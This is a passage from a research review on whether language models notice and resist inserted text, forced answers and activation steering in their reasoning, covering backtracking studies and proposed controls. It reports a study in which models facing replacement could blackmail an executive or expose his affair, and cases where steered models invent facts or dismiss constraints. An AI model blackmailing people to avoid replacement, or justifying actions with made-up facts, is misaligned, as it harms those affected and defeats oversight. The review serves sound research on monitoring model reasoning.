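Wang and colleagues then inserted text arguing for or against the model's usual choice at the start of its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in an earlier turn of the conversation. Afterward they asked the model, without letting it reason, whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. They also measured what they call resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position had moved away from the inserted one.

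When the text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared. It never flagged untouched text. But flagging and reverting often did not occur together.

| Where the opposing text was | Opus reverts without flagging it | Opus flags it but goes along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
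| Earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

Opus reverted 48.6% of the time after inserted reasoning, and in about half of those cases it did not recognize the text as foreign. Across all eight models, the correlation between detecting inserted text and resisting it was only 0.08.

Many of the reversions look like backtracking. A language model acting as judge sorted 596 of them by wording and found a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" in 63%. In one, the inserted text praises color-coded folders, and Opus finishes the sentence, then writes "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". The judge also put 40% in a category for reversions with no such phrase, so it must have given some of them both labels. Even so, forced answers evidently produce a good deal of backtracking when there is no error to correct. In a mathematics experiment, the same behaviour would count as correction whenever the model's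 usual answer was right.

### Style affects flagging, preference affects reverting

Wang and colleagues also had four other models reword the inserted text without changing its position or arguments. This separates the effect of an unfamiliar style from that of an unwelcome opinion. They report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 32 would raise a 3% rate to about 50%.

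| Model | Flagging: foreign wording | Flagging: opposed preference | Reverting: foreign wording | Reverting: opposed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In the Claude models, style mainly affected whether the model flagged the text, and preference mainly affected whether it reverted. Style didn't affect whether Gemini 3 Flash flagged the text. The other four models hardly ever flagged anything, but they also reverted far more often when the text opposed their preference, with odds ratios of about 8 to 17.

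The large effect of preference on reverting is partly built into the measure. A model that ignored the inserted text and always gave its usual answer would count as reverting every time the text contradicted that answer, and never when the text matched it. So these ratios show that a model often gives its usual answer despite the inserted text, which is enough to undermine a simple forced-answer test, but they don't show that the model notices a mismatch.

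### Foreign text inside a reasoning trace

These figures may not carry over directly to reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues couldn't write into the private reasoning of the closed models, so they put a visible thinking tag at the start of the reply and turned off the real reasoning. When Opus was allowed to explain why it had flagged such text, it cited the odd format, mainly the tag, in 97% of its explanations. The tag is probably not the whole reason, since an untampered response printed in the paper has one too. But a forced answer inside a real trace would lack this clue.

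Asking the model whether it wrote a forced answer is also a poor check. On programming tasks, some models were more likely to claim authorship of successful attempts than of failed ones, so a model's denial may reflect only its assessment that the answer is wrong. A model's silence is not reliable evidence that it treats the answer as its own either. Fourteen models continued conversations in which Wang and colleagues had replaced a turn, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on it unprompted, although several of the models could identify the replaced turns well above chance when asked. Instructions also affect the results. Warning Opus in advance about inserted text raised its reversion rate by 17 to 45 points.

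Open reasoning models provide more direct evidence. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label expressions of doubt in the 20 sentences after each of their insertions. In untouched traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate rose after every kind of insertion, though it rose least after correct steps written by another model. In one example, a model responds to such a step with "Wait, actually, that's correct because" and carries on. The extra doubt faded within about five sentences. Their paraphrases instead lowered the rate to 7.6%, so the wording around a forced answer can raise or lower backtracking.

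A possible reason is that text a model didn't write makes it less certain about what to write next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this uncertainty as entropy, the spread of a model's probability over possible next tokens. They had five chat models read one another's replies to the same 20 prompts, and every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

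Even a model's own words can have this effect when they are moved to a reply where they don't fit. Asked to describe haggis, Llama-3.1-70B begins with "Haggis is". G. and Lindsey put those words at the start of its reply to a request to think of any food. The model's next-word entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the request was about haggis. They argue that the model had already settled on a different food. Cheng and colleagues found that lowering a reasoning model's internal confidence makes it backtrack more, so a sentence that doesn't fit its context might cause backtracking even if it contains no error. Nobody has tested that link directly, and next-word entropy is not the same as confidence in an answer.

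### Resampling the text instead of inserting it

Having the model write the text itself can reduce the problem. An edit to a trace is *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of edit in scenarios where a model facing replacement can blackmail an executive or expose his affair.

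One study compared two ways of adding sentences that might deter a model, such as doubts or ethical concerns, to its reasoning. For the off-policy edits, the researchers wrote sentences by hand or took them from other models' traces or from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy edits, the model wrote many possible next sentences, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning. Off-policy edits barely changed how often the models went through with blackmail or exposure, while on-policy edits had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

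They also checked how often the text just after the new sentence simply ignored it, and repeated this check on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Ignored: blackmail | Ignored: exposing the affair | Ignored: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
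| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The pattern reverses in mathematics, where models ignored the resampled sentences most often and the handwritten ones least often. A separate measure of the local effect's size still slightly favoured resampling there. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than advice about strategy does. Most forced-answer experiments use mathematics, so we can't conclude from the blackmail result that off-policy answers always understate what a model would do with its own.

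In the blackmail scenario (third row), the model ignored its own sentences from a different trace as often as sentences by other models. Whether a sentence fits the preceding text therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it. The handwritten sentences were generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one might respond to the plan the model had just proposed, so part of the advantage of resampling may be that its sentences are more relevant.

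Inserting fixed text puts the same words into every trace, but it mixes the effect of the words with the effect of their being foreign to the model. Resampled text is much less foreign, but its wording varies from trace to trace. Resampling also works only when the model sometimes writes the wanted sentence, so it can't be used to study answers the model would never give.

A wrong passage that reads naturally may also be harder to reject. Macar and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that reached that answer without mentioning the hint, then copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt that left the hint out. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no immediate backtracking. A test that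 uses only errors that don't sound like the model's own writing could therefore make a model look better at correction than it is.

Models don't always reject an answer they didn't write. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that when models, including R1, were given a multiplication with correct steps but an altered final product, they sometimes repeated the altered product. So testing with an off-policy answer can overstate or understate how much a model backtracks, depending on the model and the text.

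### A fairer forced-commitment test

A better test would cut a trace shortly before the model states an answer and sample the next sentence many times, say 100. The experimenter would keep only the cuts where the model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a particular wrong one. In the festival question, these might be "So the answer is 15" and "So the answer is 14". The experimenter would then insert the same sampled sentence into two copies of the trace, changing only the number. A third copy would get a sampled sentence of similar length that states no answer. The model would continue from each copy many times.

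| Feature | Explanation it removes | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence comes from the model at the same cut | The model reacts to foreign style or a poor fit | The model prefers a different answer |
| Right and wrong answers have the same wording | One sentence sounds more confident than the other | One number is more surprising than the other |
| Each cut gets one right and one wrong answer | Wrong answers come from harder questions | The wrong answer is also the one the model seldom gives |
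| A neutral sentence serves as a control | Any interruption causes backtracking | Stating any answer early causes backtracking |

Choosing where to cut the working involves a compromise. Just before the answer, the working often leaves only one possible number, so few cuts there will produce both answers. An earlier cut allows more varied answers, but the forced answer then skips some of the working, and the model may go back to fill the gap even if the answer is right.

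Preference is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the model usually prefers the right answer on questions it can solve. To separate correctness from preference, the experimenter also needs questions the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the backtracking rates are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Forced answer | The model usually gives it | The model seldom gives it |
|---|---|---|
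| Right | 10% | 45% |
| Wrong | 12% | 50% |

An experiment limited to questions the model can solve would compare 10% with 50% and report a 40-point difference. Among answers the model gives about equally often, the difference is only 2 or 5 points, so nearly all of the model's apparent ability to detect errors would come from its tendency to return to its usual answer. If the model were detecting errors, the difference between the rows would stay large within each column.

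The experimenter can do the same thing within a single question by choosing a right and a wrong answer that the model gives equally often at the cut, which also makes the two answers equally surprising. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of a token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.40 has a surprise of 0.9 and one with a probability of 0.02 has a surprise of 3.9. But equal probabilities occur only when the model is undecided between two answers, so the results would be weak evidence about questions on which it is nearly certain.

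Even with all these controls, a model that backtracks more after wrong answers may not have found the mistake. It may have ignored the trace, solved the problem again and noticed that the new result was different. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a check for this, in which the experimenter inserts an error and then hides the original question, so that the model has to answer from the corrupted trace alone. If it still reaches the right answer, it must have used the trace. But reasoning models often restate the question at the start of the trace, so the experimenter would have to remove that passage too to prevent the model from starting over.

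## Whether more backtracking under intervention shows contact with the reasoning

Suppose an experimenter steers a reasoning model toward 14 in the festival question, where the right answer is 15, and the model then writes "wait" more often. A natural reading is that the model backtracked because the imposed answer conflicted with its reasoning. If so, the increase shows that the intervention reached the reasoning and that the reasoning can recover from a wrong answer.

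The best argument that more backtracking shows contact with the reasoning is based on what the model writes after "wait". An intervention that acted only on the output words should add "wait" throughout the trace without affecting the content. If the model instead goes back to the question of whether both end days count, the intervention has presumably disturbed whatever the model uses to work out the answer.

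Words alone can make a model reconsider the content, so the assumption that they can't is the argument's weak point. When Muennighoff and colleagues used budget forcing, inserting "Wait" was enough to make their model recount the letters in "raspberry" and correct itself. Steering along a direction that only made "wait" more probable could have the same effect, so even a relevant and successful recheck doesn't show where the steering acted.

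### Restarts under off-topic steering

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of resistance to steering, and it used ordinary chat models. It steered five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families while they answered 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or organize a closet. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognizable topic.

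For each run, the researchers picked a feature unrelated to the question and added its direction at every token. They set the strength so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 on average. A language model then split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt for how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic.

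In one example, Llama-3.3-70B is asked to explain how to calculate probability while steering pushes it toward the topic of body positions. It begins to write about standing, sitting and lying, breaks off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explains probability. The first attempt scores 0 and the second scores 75, though the second still includes a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

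With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In 3.8% of all responses it restarted and did better, so about half of the restarts helped. The figure for each of the four smaller models was below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart, so steering must have caused the restarts.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in the restarts, and found 26 candidates by comparing the model's activations on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%. Removing random features that were equally active left it at 7.9%. The 7.4% and 5.5% figures each come from nearly 5,000 responses, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. On 20 new questions, the share fell from 9.6% to 5.9%, but those groups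 had only about 240 responses each, so this evidence is much weaker.

McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that the 26 features monitor whether the model is on topic, since about half of them are no more active during off-topic text than during on-topic text. The automatic labels for some of the features also mention hesitation, uncertainty and realizing mistakes. The study counts only restarts that the model puts into words, so removing features that help produce those words would lower the count even if the model could still detect that it was off topic.

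### Off-topic text is enough to cause a restart

McKenzie and colleagues tested what the model was reacting to by copying the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses into a fresh reply, which the same model continued without steering. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

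Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect anything odd in its activations. Steering made the model write about the wrong subject, and the model then reacted to what it had written. If anything, steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. Any study of steering and backtracking could include this control, in which an unsteered model continues from the steered text. If the unsteered model backtracks just as often, the text explains the backtracking.

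McKenzie and colleagues put more weight on what happens after the restart, when the model stays mostly on topic although the steering continues. The text that followed 447 successful restarts scored 54.5 on average. When they gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered response, its continuations averaged 30.4. Without such a passage, the average was 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement and leave the rest unexplained.

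Case selection probably accounts for some of the unexplained half. The set included only restarts that had improved the answer, while the comparison continuations were new and could include failures. Selecting successes would produce a gap even if restarting didn't help the model resist the steering.

### How far these results apply to reasoning models

None of the five models had gone through reasoning training, and they never restarted without steering, so each restart stood out. Reasoning models already write "wait" in most traces on hard problems, so a steering experiment on them has to show an increase over that baseline. Any single "wait" is much weaker evidence than a restart was in the five models.

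The error was also unusually easy to recognize. A paragraph on body positions is obviously a bad reply to a question about probability, but recognizing that "the answer is 14" is wrong requires working out that it should be 15. McKenzie and colleagues excluded the more abstract features because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal. A direction for a particular answer, or for confidence, is probably more like the features they excluded.

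One finding that should carry over is that a model can restart more often without getting better at it. McKenzie and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic. The share of responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, but still only about half of the restarts helped. They also fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction. It too restarted more often with no change in its success rate, so both models corrected themselves more often only because they tried more often.

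### What a reasoning model writes when steering changes its decision

The tool-call experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues are closer to the case in question. When the decision stayed the same, the two language-model judges also compared the steered traces with the unsteered ones. The table combines results from both reasoning models and both benchmarks at the highest steering strengths. It covers the 602 of 800 traces on which the two judges chose the same category.

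| Steering | Decision | Traces | Argues for its action with little visible conflict | Hedges repeatedly or wavers | Much the same as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward a tool call | Changed | 161 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Toward a tool call | Kept | 154 | 4% | 18% | 78% |
| Away from a tool call | Changed | 88 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Away from a tool call | Kept | 199 | 1% | 39% | 60% |

The first of the three categories includes traces that invented facts or dismissed an obvious constraint. When steering toward a tool call succeeded, nearly every trace justified the new decision in this way. When it failed, most traces resembled those produced without steering. A model can therefore keep its decision under steering without visibly backtracking, perhaps because the steering was too weak to have an effect.

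The results for steering away from a tool call are harder to reconcile with the idea that backtracking shows resistance. If it did, hedging and wavering should be more common where the model kept its original decision, but they appeared in 69% of cases where the decision changed and 39% of cases where it didn't.

One likely explanation is that the usual reasons for not calling a tool are doubts, such as whether information is missing. In one example, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, Qwen3-4B fills in the city and calls the search tool. When the experimenters steer it away from the call, it writes nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the tool needs the state as well as the city, and ends with a request for more detail. These doubts support the decision the experimenters imposed, though a reader would take them for conscientious checking.

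The 69% and 39% come from different questions, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the decisions that changed were ones the model had written more about before any steering, although in one combination the difference was tiny. These were probably closer decisions, on which the model would hedge more anyway. The judges also had to choose one category per trace, which hides some backtracking. In the "Baby Shark" trace, for example, the steered model writes "wait" before choosing the wrong tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues class that trace as dismissing a constraint, but a count of backtracking words would include it.

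Steering can also have little effect on a reasoning model's answers, but this may not mean the model is resisting it. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar used problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as those that lead people to neglect base rates, and steered models along a direction related to the bias. In an ordinary Llama model, the share of tempting wrong answers ranged from 31% to 69%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. In a model of the same size and design distilled from R1, the share varied by only 5 points with no steady trend, although a probe could still detect the bias in the activations.

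This result is as ambiguous as Cox and colleagues' failure to steer gpt-oss-20b, because the distilled model may have reasoned its way back or the direction may play little part in how it answers. In one set of follow-up tests, Liu and Sreedhar found that the intervention barely changed the model's token probabilities. A stable answer isn't evidence of resistance if the steering had almost no effect, so researchers need to check for an effect first.

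### Four other explanations for a rise

Even if backtracking does rise, contact with the reasoning is only one possible cause.

| Other explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction favours words such as "wait" | Feed the direction straight into the output stage | It doesn't favour those words |
| Any disturbance of that size has the same effect | Steer with random directions of the same length | They raise backtracking much less |
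| The direction lowers confidence without affecting the content | Measure confidence separately | Backtracking rises more than the fall in confidence would explain |
| Longer traces offer more chances to backtrack | Count backtracking per step | The rate per step rises |

**Favouring the words.** A model's output stage multiplies the final activations by a matrix, $W_U$, to get a score for each token. The same matrix shows how much a steering direction $v$ adds directly to the scores of a set $B$ of backtracking words:

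$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} (W_U v)_b.$$

Ward and colleagues ran this check on their base-model direction, taken from the tenth layer, and found that it did not favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers favoured the words more but were less effective for steering. These results are good evidence against a direct effect on the words, but the direction could still act indirectly if later layers turn it into "wait" without changing how the model reasons about the problem.

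Ward and colleagues also compared their direction with five other interventions: random noise, the average activation, an amplified copy of the model's own activations, and directions for deduction and for setting up a problem. Their direction raised the use of "wait" far more than any of these. Noise also raised it somewhat while the text stayed coherent, so zero is the wrong baseline, because merely disturbing the activations can have an effect.

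In Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of steering direction hardly seemed to matter, and any push off topic was apparently enough to produce successful restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues steered with directions computed from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, 3.6% of responses contained a successful restart, compared with 3.8% for their chosen features.

A random direction of the same length isn't always a fair control, because a model may be insensitive to most directions in its activations, and a random one may therefore disturb it much less. A stricter control would adjust the strength until both directions changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. Both directions should also be tested on comparable questions. Cox and colleagues steered toward the wrong answer only on questions the model had answered correctly, but tested random directions on a sample that included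 its mistakes. Answers to those questions are probably less stable, which would make the random directions look more effective than they are. Here the mismatch would lead them to underestimate how much more effective steering is than random directions, but in other experiments a mismatch could lead to an overestimate.

**Lower confidence** is harder to exclude as an explanation because confidence is also an internal state that affects what the model writes. Cheng and colleagues found that lowering it makes models backtrack more and change both right and wrong answers more often. Steering toward 14 might make the model less sure of everything. To check, the experimenter could ask for a confidence rating at the same points in the trace, then steer other copies along a plain confidence direction until their ratings fall by the same amount. The original model's backtracking would suggest a reaction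 to 14 in particular only if it exceeded the backtracking in those copies.

**Longer traces.** If each step has a probability $q$ of containing a backtrack, and steps are independent, the probability of at least one backtrack in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 2%, a trace of 5 steps contains a backtrack about 10% of the time and a trace of 18 steps about 30% of the time. The share of traces with backtracking can therefore triple while the model's tendency to backtrack stays the same. Steering often makes traces longer. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, the average trace roughly doubled in length when steering pushed GLM-Z1-9B away from tool calls on one benchmark, whether or not the decision changed. With $q$ still at 2%, doubling a trace from 5 steps to 10 would raise the share from about 10% to 18%.

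Totals also don't show what the extra text consists of. Subtracting either Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction or their commitment direction after a mid-trace proposal made models state their answer more often. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, subtracting the confidence direction added one proposal for every 440–580 extra tokens, which leaves room for some reasoning in between. Subtracting the commitment direction added one for every 125–140 extra tokens, so those models were mostly restating the answer. The distilled R1 model did not show this difference.

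Dividing the number of backtracks by trace length can also mislead, because backtracking itself makes a trace longer. If steering causes one real reconsideration that takes 1,000 tokens, the rate per token may fall. Counting backtracks over a fixed stretch, such as the first ten sentences after the imposed answer, avoids most of this problem.

The experimenter should also decide what counts as backtracking before looking at any steered text. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* fixed its list of phrases in advance, so nobody could select phrases because their counts had risen. But the list includes "instead" and "rather than", which also appear in ordinary explanations, so an intervention that only changed the prose style could raise the count.

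### How one control changes the evidence

Some invented numbers show how much a single control can matter. An experimenter runs 100 traces without steering and 100 with it, and the share that backtrack rises from 10% to 30%. Beforehand, they thought it equally likely that the intervention would or would not make contact with the reasoning. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{contact} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{no contact} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{contact})}{P(\text{no contact})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{contact})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no contact})}.$$

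The first ratio on the right is 1, so the result depends only on the second. If contact predicts a backtracking rate of exactly 30%, which is a generous assumption, the probability of seeing exactly 30 cases in 100 is 8.7%.

Without contact, the probability of the data depends on how much backtracking a disturbance alone would cause, which the experimenter hasn't measured. Suppose they think there is a one-in-ten chance that a disturbance would also produce a rate of 30%, and that otherwise the rate would stay at 10%. At a rate of 10%, 30 cases in 100 would almost never happen, so the probability of the data without contact is about a tenth of 8.7%, or 0.87%. The data are therefore about ten times as probable with contact as without it, which raises the probability of contact from 50% to 91%.

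The experimenter then steers 100 more traces with a random direction of the same length, and 25% of them backtrack. This measured rate replaces the earlier guess about disturbance. If there is no contact with the reasoning, the real direction should also make about 25% of traces backtrack, and at that rate the probability that exactly 30 of 100 backtrack is 4.6%.

| | Probability of the data with contact | Probability of the data without contact | Ratio | Probability of contact |
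|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 8.7% | 0.87% | 10 | 91% |
| Random direction gives 25% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 1.9 | 65% |

The same 30% is now weak evidence. Even a 65% probability of contact is too high, because the rate for random directions, 25 cases in 100, is only an estimate. Allowing for that uncertainty lowers the ratio to at most about 1.4 and the probability to at most 58%.

The result also depends on how much contact was expected to raise the backtracking rate. If an experimenter had expected contact to raise it to 40%, the observed 30% would be evidence against contact, because 30 cases in 100 are more probable at a rate of 25% than at 40%. The probability of contact would then fall to about 18%.

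A larger experiment could restore some of the evidence. With 1,000 traces in each group and the same rates, the ratio could reach 23 and the probability of contact 96%, if contact and disturbance were the only possible explanations. But a direction that favours "wait" or lowers confidence would also cause more backtracking than a random direction, so more data can't replace the other controls.

### What would show correction

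If backtracking still rises after controlling for wording, disturbance and length, this shows that the intervention reached something upstream of the words. Ward and colleagues' direction largely meets this standard, since they also controlled for length by measuring backtracking as a share of all words.

An intervention can reach something upstream of backtracking without provoking a correction. Venhoff and colleagues raised backtracking on 50 unseen tasks by adding a direction, but they didn't impose a wrong answer for the model to resist. Backtracking can also rise because the reasoning is failing, as in the late bursts that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found more often in wrong traces. To show correction, an experiment has to establish more about the backtracking than that it increased.

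**The backtracking must depend on whether the imposed answer is wrong.** In the festival question, the experimenter would steer some copies of the trace toward 14 and others toward 15, with equal strength. If the model backtracks equally often in both cases, it is reacting to the steering and not to the error. As with forced answers, the experiment also needs questions that the model usually gets wrong. Esakkiraja and colleagues' benchmarks would work because they specify the right action for each request. An experimenter could steer some of the model's wrong decisions toward the right action and check whether the model resists this as much as it resists steering toward a wrong one.

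**The text must identify the fault.** "Wait, both end days count, so 14 is one too few" explains what is wrong with 14. "Wait, let me double-check" and the probability example's "Wait, I made a mistake!" don't identify any fault. The fault must also be real. In the salon example, the steered model names a specific problem with the city, but that problem hadn't stopped it from making the call before. The person or program judging the explanation shouldn't know which traces were steered, or in which direction.

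This requirement will miss some real corrections. A model may solve the problem again and change its answer from 14 to 15 without any explanation in the trace of what was wrong with 14. The final answer is then better, but the trace gives no evidence that the model found the error.

**If backtracking corrects the answer, blocking it must change the outcome.** Suppose the model ends on 15 in 60% of traces despite being steered toward 14. The experimenter keeps the steering on, and whenever the model starts to reconsider, the software discards that sentence and draws another. If the model still ends on 15 in 60% of traces, the backtracking didn't correct the answer. If the figure drops to 20%, it probably did. Any interruption may lower the figure somewhat, so the software should also discard the same number of ordinary sentences in other copies for comparison.

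When McKenzie and colleagues removed 26 features, the share of responses with a successful restart fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. But that measure counts only responses with a restart, so it would fall whenever restarts became rarer, even if the model recovered just as often without an explicit restart. About half of the responses with a restart improved, both before and after the removal. Showing that the restarts mattered would require comparing the quality of final answers across all responses.

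The removal experiment in *Backtracking is Decorative* measured final accuracy, which stayed the same, but it didn't impose wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong answers, but these were the models' own. When they suppressed backtracking by raising confidence, the number of corrected continuations fell from 42 to 28 out of 260 in Olmo 3, and from 36 to 34 out of 228 in Qwen 3. The steering was three times as strong in Olmo 3, which may explain the larger drop. Some of Olmo 3's corrections may have depended on backtracking, but the 260 continuations came from only 65 proposals, so the difference could be due to chance.
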